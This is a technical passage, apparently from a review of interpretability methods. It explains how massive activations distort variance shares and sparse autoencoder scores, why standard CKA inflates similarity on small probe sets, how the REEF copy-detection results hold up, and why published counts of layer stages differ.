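The result can also depend on whether the software adds a special start-of-text token. *House of Cards* (2024) found that adding this token to Mistral-7B's input moved the massive activations from the first full stop to the start token. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the start token in Gemma-2-2B cut PC1's share from 77% to 9%. Some software adds the token automatically, so two researchers with the same model and text could report very different variances without knowing why.

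The peak value is much more stable than the variance. For four models, Chen and colleagues repeated their measurement on random subsets of their 5,000 samples, five times at each size. The standard deviation of the peak was at most 10.1% of its mean with 1,000 samples and 8.2% with 2,000. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because two subsets of 2,000 share about 800 samples. Still, this variation is small compared with the differences of several thousandfold between models.

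But a stable peak doesn't imply a stable variance. In the worked example, the peak is 1,000 at both text lengths because a maximum doesn't depend on how often the extreme value occurs. A maximum also can't fall as the probe set grows. Chen and colleagues note that rarer inputs or longer texts could affect the peaks they measured, and they tested nothing beyond 4,096 tokens.

### How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

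Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. To see how this affects the usual score, they split the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

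where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 held 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% for everything else. The SAEs left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but they missed about a third of the variance outside PC1 (0.037/0.112).

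The score also changes with text length. One publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance in 128-token pieces of text but only 88.1% in 2,049-token pieces. Outside PC1, it did slightly better on the long pieces, explaining 82.2% of the variance compared with 80.6% on the short ones, so the lower overall score doesn't show that the SAE struggles with long texts.

Massive activations also affected which features looked important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

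Their explanation is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. It can use one feature that points along PC1, or several that point partly along it and cancel each other out in other directions. The SAEs in the main experiments limited how many features could be active but not how strongly, so both solutions were equally good and each training run produced a different set. Removing one feature from such a set breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important. When the researchers added a penalty on activation strength, which penalizes the cancelling solutions more, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, which is good evidence for the explanation.

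The choice of tokens mattered almost as much. Delisle and Tan ranked the GPT-2 features again without retraining anything, this time ignoring the first position of each passage when measuring damage. The share of top features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%.

The proposed fix is to remove PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back afterwards. In the models where top features had been less reproducible than average, the share that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Elsewhere the share was already high and changed little. It went from 92% to 94.5% in Gemma-2-9B, which is within the margin of error, and from 96% to 92% in the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 held only 11% of the variance.

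A large PC1 doesn't guarantee that the fix will work, either. In DINOv2, an image model, PC1 held 96% of the variance, but the fix reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 only from 34.3% to 33.3%. The share of all features that recurred fell from 29% to 17%. In two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the fix also made another model's descriptions of the top features worse at predicting where those features were active, although the descriptions improved in five other models.

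### What each remedy discards

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of every text. It works in some models and fails in others, as these measurements by Delisle and Tan show:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start token | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
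| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In the last three rows, other tokens must also carry extreme values, so researchers need to remeasure the share after dropping the first token. The model relies on what they discard, but it may contain little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position, the predictions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B were almost unaffected, but those of Qwen-2.5-7B became much worse.

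Dropping tokens by vector length catches extreme values wherever they occur. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing every token whose vector was more than ten times the median length discarded 0.8% of tokens and cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. But the cutoff needs checking, because in a late layer a limit of twenty times the median removed nothing, and PC1 kept 75% of the variance. An SAE trained without the extreme tokens also can't reconstruct them well later. For GPT-2, such an SAE had a total squared error 3.5 times the variance, which is worse than predicting the mean activation every time.

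Normalising divides each token's activation vector by its length. This keeps every token and stops any one of them from dominating, but it discards the lengths. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs trained on a version of normalised activations left 47% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained after rescaling, compared with 32% for ordinary SAEs.

Normalising can still be necessary. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, found that probing classifiers for detecting hallucinations failed on their 8-billion-parameter Apertus model because its activation vectors grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. The classifiers worked after the researchers added layer normalisation and fixed numerical precision problems. They don't report the effect of each change separately. For a model like this, a chart of raw variance by layer would mainly show the vectors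 getting longer, and a normalised chart would hide that growth.

Robust measures of spread, such as the median absolute deviation, limit the influence of extreme values. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the activations from their median. In the text-length example it is near 0 for both short and long texts, which correctly shows that ordinary tokens hardly vary. But it does not reflect anything that happens on fewer than half the tokens. A unit that is active on 10% of tokens and exactly zero on the rest also has a median absolute deviation of 0, so the measure is nearly useless for sparse layers. The median absolute deviations of separate units also don't add up to a total for the layer, so they can't replace shares of variance.

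Reporting the extreme tokens separately discards the least. If a fraction $p$ of tokens are first tokens, with mean $\mu_F$ and variance $\sigma_F^2$, and the others have mean $\mu_O$ and variance $\sigma_O^2$, the overall variance is

$$\sigma^2=p\,\sigma_F^2+(1-p)\,\sigma_O^2+p(1-p)(\mu_F-\mu_O)^2.$$

In the text-length example, almost all of the variance comes from the last term. If a paper reports the two means, the two variances and $p$, readers can estimate the variance for texts of another length by changing $p$. This estimate is only approximate, because activations on ordinary tokens also change as a text goes on, and for models like Qwen-2.5-7B the calculation needs a separate group for extreme tokens that come later.

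## Why does CKA report similarity that is not there?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by measuring whether inputs with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. For example, both layers might give "cat" and "dog" similar vectors and "car" a different one. When a probe set has few inputs and the layers have many units, the standard formula gives high scores even to layers that have nothing in common.

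### From two tables to one score

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables of two layers, with one row for each of $n$ inputs, in the same order. In this toy example each layer has a single unit:

| Input | Layer A | Layer A, centered | Layer B | Layer B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| car | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

CKA first takes the dot product of every pair of rows in each layer's matrix. This gives an $n \times n$ table called a Gram matrix, $K = XX^\top$ for the first layer and $L = YY^\top$ for the second. A large positive entry means that the layer gives those two inputs similar vectors. Both Gram matrices are $n \times n$ however many units the layers have, so CKA can compare them entry by entry.

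The second step is centering, which removes whatever all the inputs have in common. Multiplying on both sides by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ has the same effect as subtracting each unit's mean first:

$$HKH=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad HLH=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&1&1\\-2&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third step multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. This sum, divided by $(n-1)^2$, is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

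$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

In the example the products add up to 9, so HSIC is $9/4 = 2.25$. Doubling every activation would change this value, so the last step divides by the HSIC of each layer with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

Each layer's HSIC with itself is $36/4 = 9$, so CKA is $2.25/9 = 0.25$. With one unit per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976 to extend the squared correlation to whole tables.

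Shuffling layer B's rows shows what score chance would produce. The shuffle pairs B's one active response with "cat", "dog" or "car" at random. The three possible pairings score 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5. The measured similarity is half that average. The average is a null baseline, or floor, and it is far from zero because there are only three inputs.

### Why the diagonal takes over

The false similarity shrinks with more inputs but grows with more units. If two layers of width $d$ have activations drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their true CKA, the value in the limit of many inputs, is 0.

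Each diagonal entry of $K$ is the dot product of an input's vector with itself. It is a sum of $d$ squares, so it's about $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products that are as often negative as positive. Its average is 0 and its typical size is $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 8{,}192$, the diagonal entries are around 8,192 and the others are typically around plus or minus 91.

Both layers have this pattern, and CKA counts it as agreement. In the numerator, the $n$ diagonal products are each about $d^2$, while the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, because their signs in one layer have nothing to do with their signs in the other. In the denominator the off-diagonal entries are squared, so they don't cancel, and there are about $n^2$ of them with an average square of $d$. Leaving out centering, which makes little difference unless $n$ is tiny,

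$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{n d^2}{n d^2+n^2 d}=\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

Every input resembles itself in any layer, so two layers agree on this even if they are otherwise unrelated. When the number of features $d$ is much larger than the number of probe inputs $n$, this agreement makes up nearly the whole CKA score.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with random numbers in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, they measured a CKA of 0.976, which matches the formula's value of $8{,}192/8{,}392$.

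For layers of different widths, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the floor as $1/\sqrt{(1+n/d_x)(1+n/d_y)}$, which reduces to $d/(d+n)$ when the widths are equal. Here is the equal-width floor for some common widths:

| Inputs | Width 768 | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
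| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Comparing models of different sizes is risky, as the scores across a row show. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated wide layers score about twice as high as two unrelated narrow ones.

The inflation doesn't go away when the layers really are similar. If the true CKA is $c$, the same approximations give

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d+cn}{d+n},$$

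which is a weighted average of 1 and the true value. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, a true value of 0 comes out as 0.976 and a true value of 0.25 as 0.982, so almost the whole scale is squeezed into its top 2.4%. Gröger and colleagues prove the extreme case. With the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA of two partly similar random layers tends to 1 as they get wider, regardless of how similar they truly are.

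### Why real models have a lower floor

Real activations are much less spread out than independent random numbers. A layer of 4,096 units may put most of its variance into a few dozen directions, and the floor depends on those directions more than on the number of units. The usual way to count them is the participation ratio,

$$\gamma=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. A hundred directions with equal variance give $\gamma = 100$. Four directions with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variance give only 1.9.

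A review of the statistics literature, *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013), gives the exact average of the RV coefficient, and so of linear CKA, over all shufflings of the rows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\beta_x\beta_y}}{n-1},$$

where $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ are the two layers' participation ratios in the probe set itself. In the "cat, dog, car" example both are 1, since each layer has a single unit, and the formula gives $1/2$, as the shuffling did.

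The participation ratio in a small sample is lower than the true one, because $n$ inputs can't spread over more than $n-1$ directions once they are centered. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), when the inputs' vectors have similar lengths and every unit is recorded, the two are related by roughly $1/\beta = 1/\gamma + 1/n$. Putting this into the shuffling formula gives a floor of about

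$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n}.$$

So $\gamma$ takes the place of $d$. The two are equal for independent random numbers, which is why the simple formula matched the random-number experiment so closely.

Random noise can make two models look more alike because it spreads variance over more directions, which raises $\gamma$ and therefore the floor. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that standard CKA in language models rose when the researchers added noise to one set of representations, and also when they shuffled the inputs to break their correspondence. Researchers also identify stages from CKA heatmaps, and if $\gamma$ changes from layer to layer, some of the pattern in a heatmap will come from the changing floor.

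A low floor doesn't guarantee that a high CKA score reflects broad similarity either. Massive activations can put more than 90% of a layer's variance along one direction, which makes $\gamma$ little more than 1 and the average shuffled score tiny. But if two models produce an enormous vector on the first token of every text, those tokens alone will push CKA towards 1, however differently the models treat the other tokens.

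### The debiased estimator

The cure for the diagonal is to leave it out. HSIC can be written as three averages over randomly chosen inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, where $k$ and $l$ are the dot products in the two layers:

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)\,l(x,y)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)\,l(x,z)]+\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\,\mathbb{E}[l(x,y)].$$

The first average is large when pairs of inputs that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other. The second and third do the work of centering, by removing the agreement that would arise if every pair were simply fairly similar in both layers. The standard estimator goes wrong by letting $x$ and $y$ be the same input. The debiased estimator uses only distinct inputs in each average:

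$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i u_i v_i+\frac{UV}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

Here $u_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of the uncentered matrix $K$ without its diagonal entry, $v_i$ is the same for $L$, and $U$ and $V$ are the totals of these row sums. Leaving out the diagonal removes each input's similarity to itself. That isn't quite enough, because $\sum_i u_i v_i$ and $UV$ still contain some terms in which an input appears twice. The unusual divisors, $n-1$, $n-2$ and $n-3$, cancel the contribution of those terms. (They also mean that the estimator needs at least four inputs.)

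Debiased CKA uses $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ for all three terms in the ratio. In the random-number experiment of Tang and colleagues, this reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001. The score can now be slightly negative, as expected, because unbiased estimates of a true value of zero sometimes fall below it. Chun and colleagues note that a small bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates isn't itself unbiased. The correction also doesn't address sampling variance, which has to be estimated separately, for example with a bootstrap.

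Statisticians had an unbiased estimator of HSIC by 2007, and the researchers who popularized CKA for neural networks in 2019 recommended it in an updated version of their paper. Researchers still used standard CKA, and in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) aimed to show neuroscientists how it was affecting their results.

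The first comparison was between a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and other random tables with 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The formula for unequal widths gives a standard CKA of 0.07 at 10 columns and 0.71 at 250,000.

One study compared two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. As a control, the recordings were shuffled so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. Even with the shuffled recordings, standard CKA rose through the layers of both networks, which a researcher could easily have taken as evidence that later layers are more brain-like. With MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal, and with fMRI the unshuffled score was only slightly higher. Debiased CKA showed a small similarity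 with fMRI and none with MEG.

### Too few neurons bias CKA downwards

Chun and colleagues argue that the number of neurons still affects debiased CKA, contrary to what Murphy and colleagues concluded. Debiased CKA gives zero for unrelated tables, however many neurons they have, but it corrects only for having too few inputs. When the true similarity isn't zero, having too few neurons causes a separate error that lowers the score.

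The reason is much like the reason for the first bias. The denominator of CKA compares each layer with itself, so every neuron gets multiplied by itself. If the researcher has recorded only a small sample of neurons, these terms make the denominator too large. The numerator compares different neurons and doesn't have the problem, so the ratio comes out too low. For $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ recorded neurons, from populations with participation ratios $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, the average debiased score is approximately

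$$\mathrm{CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}.$$

Suppose two populations are identical in structure, so that the true CKA is 1, and both have a participation ratio of 300. With 200 neurons from each, the expected score is only 0.40, and showing more inputs won't raise it.

Chun and colleagues tested this on electrode recordings from three areas of the visual cortex in two monkeys. They split the electrodes within one area into two groups, which should match almost perfectly. Both standard and debiased CKA were well below 1, and dropped further with fewer electrodes. The researchers' own estimator, which also leaves out each neuron's product with itself, stayed close to 1.

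The error can also produce an apparent finding. Chun and colleagues compared how one brain area responds to two categories of object. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, debiased CKA was low, which would suggest that V1 already separates the categories. With their correction, the score was near 1, which fits the usual view that V1 detects simple visual patterns rather than objects.

Researchers who study a language model can normally record every unit in a layer, so they don't miss any neurons. The downward bias matters when they keep only a random subset of units to save storage, or when they compare a model with a brain.

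### REEF

The best-documented use of CKA on a small probe set is a method for detecting copied models. Developers sometimes take an openly released model, train it a little further and present it as their own. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed detecting such copies by running the original and the suspect on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and computing standard CKA between their layers.

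In their tests, CKA distinguished derived models from unrelated ones very well. The original model was Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 units per layer. Its average CKA was 0.96 with models derived from it and 0.24 with unrelated models. At layer 18, which they used from then on, the scores were 0.997 and 0.22. Even a version trained on another 700 billion tokens scored 0.996. Their results table divides scores into bands above 0.8, from 0.5 to 0.8, and below 0.5.

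The scores for unrelated models show how much effective dimension matters. For random numbers of width 4,096, the floor at 200 inputs would be 0.95. Unrelated models scored 0.22, so the floor can't have been much above that, and by the formula the effective dimension $\gamma$ was probably below 60.

The original paper also contained a sign of bias. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10 to 1,000 samples. The scores of derived models stayed near 1 throughout, while those of unrelated models fell as samples were added and settled below 0.2 after 200 to 300 samples. Zhang and colleagues explain that unrelated models are more distinct and so need more samples, but a floor of $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$ would produce the same curve.

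Tang and colleagues then repeated the test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared all 14 with each other at layer 18, again with 200 TruthfulQA samples. Two versions of the same model counted as related, which makes 7 related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

| Average score | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
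| Related pairs | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Difference | 0.125 | 0.155 |

With standard CKA, every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. Debiasing helped a little, but the scores of related and unrelated pairs still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is unrelated by this definition, and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

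The table also allows a rough check on the theory. If standard CKA is a weighted average of 1 and the debiased value, the weight on 1 is the floor. The floor is 0.20 when estimated from the unrelated pairs and 0.21 from the related pairs, and both correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 50. The two estimates could have differed, so the formula seems to describe these models fairly well. Bias added only about 0.07 to the average score for unrelated pairs, so it was not the main problem here.

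A separate experiment by Tang and colleagues helps explain the other 0.65. They computed debiased CKA across the layers of the seven base models and got an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Training therefore accounts for a good part of the similarity, probably because the models learned from similar text with similar goals. But 0.46 is surprisingly high for networks that have learned nothing. A likely reason is that they all received the same questions, and even a random network tends to give similar vectors to similar inputs.

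It's less clear why unrelated models scored 0.72 in Tang and colleagues' reproduction but 0.22 in the original paper. The models were different, and newer ones may have more training data in common. Processing details could matter too. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which also reproduced REEF, divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation so that a few units with large values couldn't dominate the score. It reported a CKA of 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and that model's instruction-tuned version, far below the roughly 0.99 that the original paper found for fine-tuned models.

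REEF still ranks models well. In that reproduction, which covered 34 models, it put the right answer first in 15 of 22 searches and among the top three in 21. A related pair outscored an unrelated one 95% or 97% of the time, depending on which pairs were included. That would be useful for listing suspects, but it's much weaker as proof, because among 400 unrelated pairs, about 20 would outscore a typical related pair.

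Fixed cutoffs are even less safe. The original paper tested FuseLLM-7B, a model built by merging three others, and counted scores of 0.67 and 0.62 as correctly identifying two of its sources. Those scores are well above the paper's average of 0.24 for unrelated models, but below the average that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models.

Debiasing makes CKA a better estimate of how similar two sets of representations are, but it can't identify the cause of the similarity. Copying a model produces high similarity, but so do similar training data and, to some extent, processing the same text. To use CKA as evidence of copying, one needs to know how high it goes among models that are of the same generation as the suspected copy and definitely weren't copied.

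### Which floor to report

These results involve three baselines. Shuffling the inputs shows what the score would be if the layers had nothing in common. Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture, and unrelated trained models show how much comes from learning similar things. For debiased CKA, the shuffled baseline should be about 0, and Tang and colleagues reported 0.46 for untrained networks and 0.69 for unrelated trained models. A score of 0.6 would therefore be clear evidence that two layers share some structure, but not that one model was copied from the other, since unrelated trained models score higher.

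The shuffled floor is the easiest to get, since it needs no extra models. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling one layer's rows many times (200 in their experiments) and recomputing the score each time. They take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score $s$ to

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

with anything below $\tau$ counted as 0. For CKA the results closely match the debiased estimator, and the same procedure works for measures that have no debiased version. They used it to re-test a well-known claim that models become more alike as they grow.

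The shuffled data has to go through the same analysis as the real data. Many papers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers and record the best match. They found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

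Shuffling also assumes the rows are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not. If 2,000 tokens come from ten texts, two layers can score as similar merely because both separate the ten topics. Shuffling single tokens destroys that similarity, which makes the floor too low. Gröger and colleagues suggest shuffles that preserve the grouping, for instance by moving whole blocks.

Another option is a measure whose score for unrelated layers doesn't depend on width. Mutual nearest neighbours finds each input's $k$ closest inputs in each layer and computes the share that the two lists have in common. For unrelated layers the average is $k/(n-1)$, so with ten neighbours and 200 inputs it is about 0.05, whether the layers have 800 units or 8,000. But it measures a narrower kind of similarity, because it ignores how far apart the inputs are.

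Some recent papers report the baselines a reader needs to interpret similarity scores. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, includes both a shuffled control and a random-network control when comparing similarity measures on image classifiers. *TextNCA* gives its floor in the caption of its CKA heatmap as about 0.20 at 2,048 tokens, which matches the formula for 512 independent dimensions. The heatmap has a block of intermediate states whose scores with each other are all above 0.85, and a score of 0.85 is still about 0.81 after subtracting the floor and rescaling. A reader can therefore tell from the caption alone that the small sample does not explain the similarity within that block.

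## How many stages do a model's layers form, and why does the count change?

A stage is a run of neighbouring layers that researchers treat as one phase of processing. To look for stages, they often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a model and draw the scores as a heatmap, with the layers in order along both axes. Neighbouring layers that resemble each other form a bright square on the diagonal, and each square is a candidate stage.

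Counting the stages in the heatmap requires a further rule. The simplest is to count the squares by eye. Another is to set a threshold and draw a boundary wherever the similarity between two adjacent layers falls below it. Clustering algorithms group similar layers automatically, but the researcher usually has to choose the number of groups or a cutoff for merging them, so the count depends partly on that choice.

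A change-point rule looks for places where the pattern of similarity shifts abruptly. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, use one based on whole rows of the heatmap. If $M_{\ell,j}$ is the CKA between layers $\ell$ and $j$, the transition score between layer $\ell$ and the next is

$$\delta_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(M_{\ell+1,j}-M_{\ell,j}\right)^2}.$$

The score is high when layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ relate differently to the rest of the network. The score combines many CKA values, so one noisy pair affects it less than it would affect a threshold on adjacent layers. But the researcher still has to choose how high a peak must be to count as a boundary.

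### Two stages or four

Here are invented CKA scores for the adjacent layers of a ten-layer model:

| Layers | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the only boundary is between layers 5 and 6, so the model has two stages. With a threshold of 0.94, there are also boundaries between layers 2 and 3 and between layers 8 and 9, so it has four stages. Both thresholds are reasonable, and the scores give no reason to prefer either.

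Sampling error can change the count even when the threshold is fixed. Suppose the table gives the true scores, the threshold is 0.90, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The score of 0.91 will then come out below 0.90 about 31% of the time, and the score of 0.92 about 16% of the time. A researcher would find two stages with probability 58%, three with probability 37% and four with probability 5%. In practice all the scores come from the same texts, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would make finding two stages or four stages more likely.

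Reducing the risk for the 0.91 score from 31% to 5% requires shrinking the error from 0.02 to about 0.006, which takes roughly 11 times as many independent texts. Adding more text can't settle whether the threshold should be 0.90 or 0.94.

Small probe sets also bias uncorrected CKA scores towards 1. In this example, a floor of 0.5 would raise the lowest score from 0.82 to 0.91, so a threshold of 0.90 would give a single stage.

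### What the published counts rest on

Published counts of the stages in language models range from two to four. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) finds two phases. *CAST* reports three, and *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) also proposes three, one of which it sometimes splits in two. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) suggests four. Goel and colleagues compare two models and find more transitions in one than in the other.

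| Work | Count | Basis | Inputs or models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAST* | 3 | Blocks in a CKA heatmap | 2,000 Wikipedia sequences |
| Shao and colleagues | 3 or 4 | Cosine similarity of activation vectors | Four sets of reasoning problems, in five languages |
| Haim and McNamee | 2 | Effects of altering activations | 337 short arithmetic prompts |
| Lad and colleagues | 4 | Effects of deleting and swapping layers | Several model families and sizes |
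| Goel and colleagues | More in Qwen3-4B than in Llama-3.1-8B | Jumps between rows of a CKA heatmap | 200 chat samples |

Only two of the five use CKA. The counts therefore don't all measure the same quantity, and a model could have two phases by one measure and four by another without contradiction. How well the evidence supports each count is a separate question.

*CAST* identifies three phases (feature extraction, compression and specialization) by looking at a heatmap, with no numerical cutoff and no second corpus. It bootstraps its 2,000 sequences only for other statistics, including effective rank, which counts the directions that matter in a linear approximation of what a layer does to its input. Effective rank dipped in the middle layers in all 20 resamples. This is good evidence for compression in those layers on this kind of text, but it doesn't test the number of phases.

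GPT-2's effective ranks start at 683, 740 and 728, fall to 323 at the fourth layer, and then rise at every layer to 756 at the last. The drop makes the first boundary between stages obvious. The second boundary, where compression is supposed to give way to specialization, could go almost anywhere on the climb, because the rank rises by between 27 and 88 at each layer, with no sudden jump. The same results table gives the 12 layers seven different roles, taken from earlier studies.

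The depth of the dip also depends on a cutoff. A direction counts towards effective rank if its strength exceeds some fraction of the strongest direction's, and varying that fraction moved the fourth layer's effective rank from 64 to 507. Effective rank stayed high in every layer when a nonlinear approximation replaced the linear one.

Shao and colleagues instead reasoned that if a model turns a question into something abstract before answering it, the same question in English and Chinese should produce similar vectors in the middle layers and less similar ones at either end. They measured the similarity at the last token of each question, averaging over 1,000 random draws, for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. It rose, levelled off and then fell across the layers, and they named these three stages conceptualization, reasoning and textualization.

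They place the first boundary where the rise stops accelerating. If $g_k$ is the similarity at layer $k$, this is the first layer where

$$g_{k+1}-2g_k+g_{k-1}$$

changes sign. For Llama-3-8B on one set of logic problems, $g$ begins 0.582, 0.640, 0.745, 0.772. The expression is +0.047 and then −0.078, so the boundary is at layer 2. Differences of differences magnify noise, and over the 32 published values the sign changes nearly 20 times. The first change is one of the largest, though, and the boundary came out at layer 2 for most tasks and languages, so it looks fairly secure.

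The split in the reasoning stage is more fragile. Shao and colleagues call layers "idle" if the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeds 0.94, a threshold they chose because similarity levels off at about 0.95 in the most redundant layers. Llama-3-8B had idle layers on all four sets of problems, while Qwen2-7B had them on only one set, where the idle segment was two layers long. The same rule therefore gives four segments for Llama and either three or four for Qwen, depending on the problems. Shao and colleagues expect this because they think harder problems leave fewer layers idle. But the threshold is only about 0.01 below the plateau, so a small shift in similarity from any cause would have the same effect.

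They also tested whether the segments do different jobs by storing one segment's weights at lower precision and measuring the loss of accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell most on all four sets of problems when the active reasoning layers were degraded. But that segment contains 18 or 20 of the model's 32 layers, while conceptualization and textualization have two each. Degrading a larger segment should reduce accuracy more even if every layer is equally important.

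Haim and McNamee changed activations and measured the effect, which gives more direct evidence about function. Their main task has 144 prompts asking which month falls a given number of months after another. To turn "January" into "February", they added the difference between the two words' average activations to the activation for "January" at one layer, then recorded how far the model's answer moved. Changing an input word this way worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while pushing the final token towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

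They put the boundary where the two effects are equal. When they repeated the experiment on 49 prompts about days of the week and 144 about clock times, the boundary moved by no more than 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in the models they used. This is the most precise check of a boundary among the five works, although all three tasks are the same kind of arithmetic in nearly the same wording. It is better evidence for the boundary's position than for the number of phases, because an experiment that looks for where two curves cross will find two phases. A third kind of intervention might have revealed another.

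Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones and measured how much performance dropped. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the 2025 conference version, reports that models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and that the early and final layers were the most sensitive. That pattern alone suggests three regions: a fragile start, a robust middle and a fragile end. The fourth stage comes from other measurements.

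Lad and colleagues call their division of a model's layers into four stages a hypothesis, and that label seems right. Different measurements mark different stages, so no single measurement has to show all four. In the second stage, for example, probing classifiers become more accurate while the model makes little progress towards its prediction. In the last, neurons that suppress particular next tokens outnumber those that promote them.

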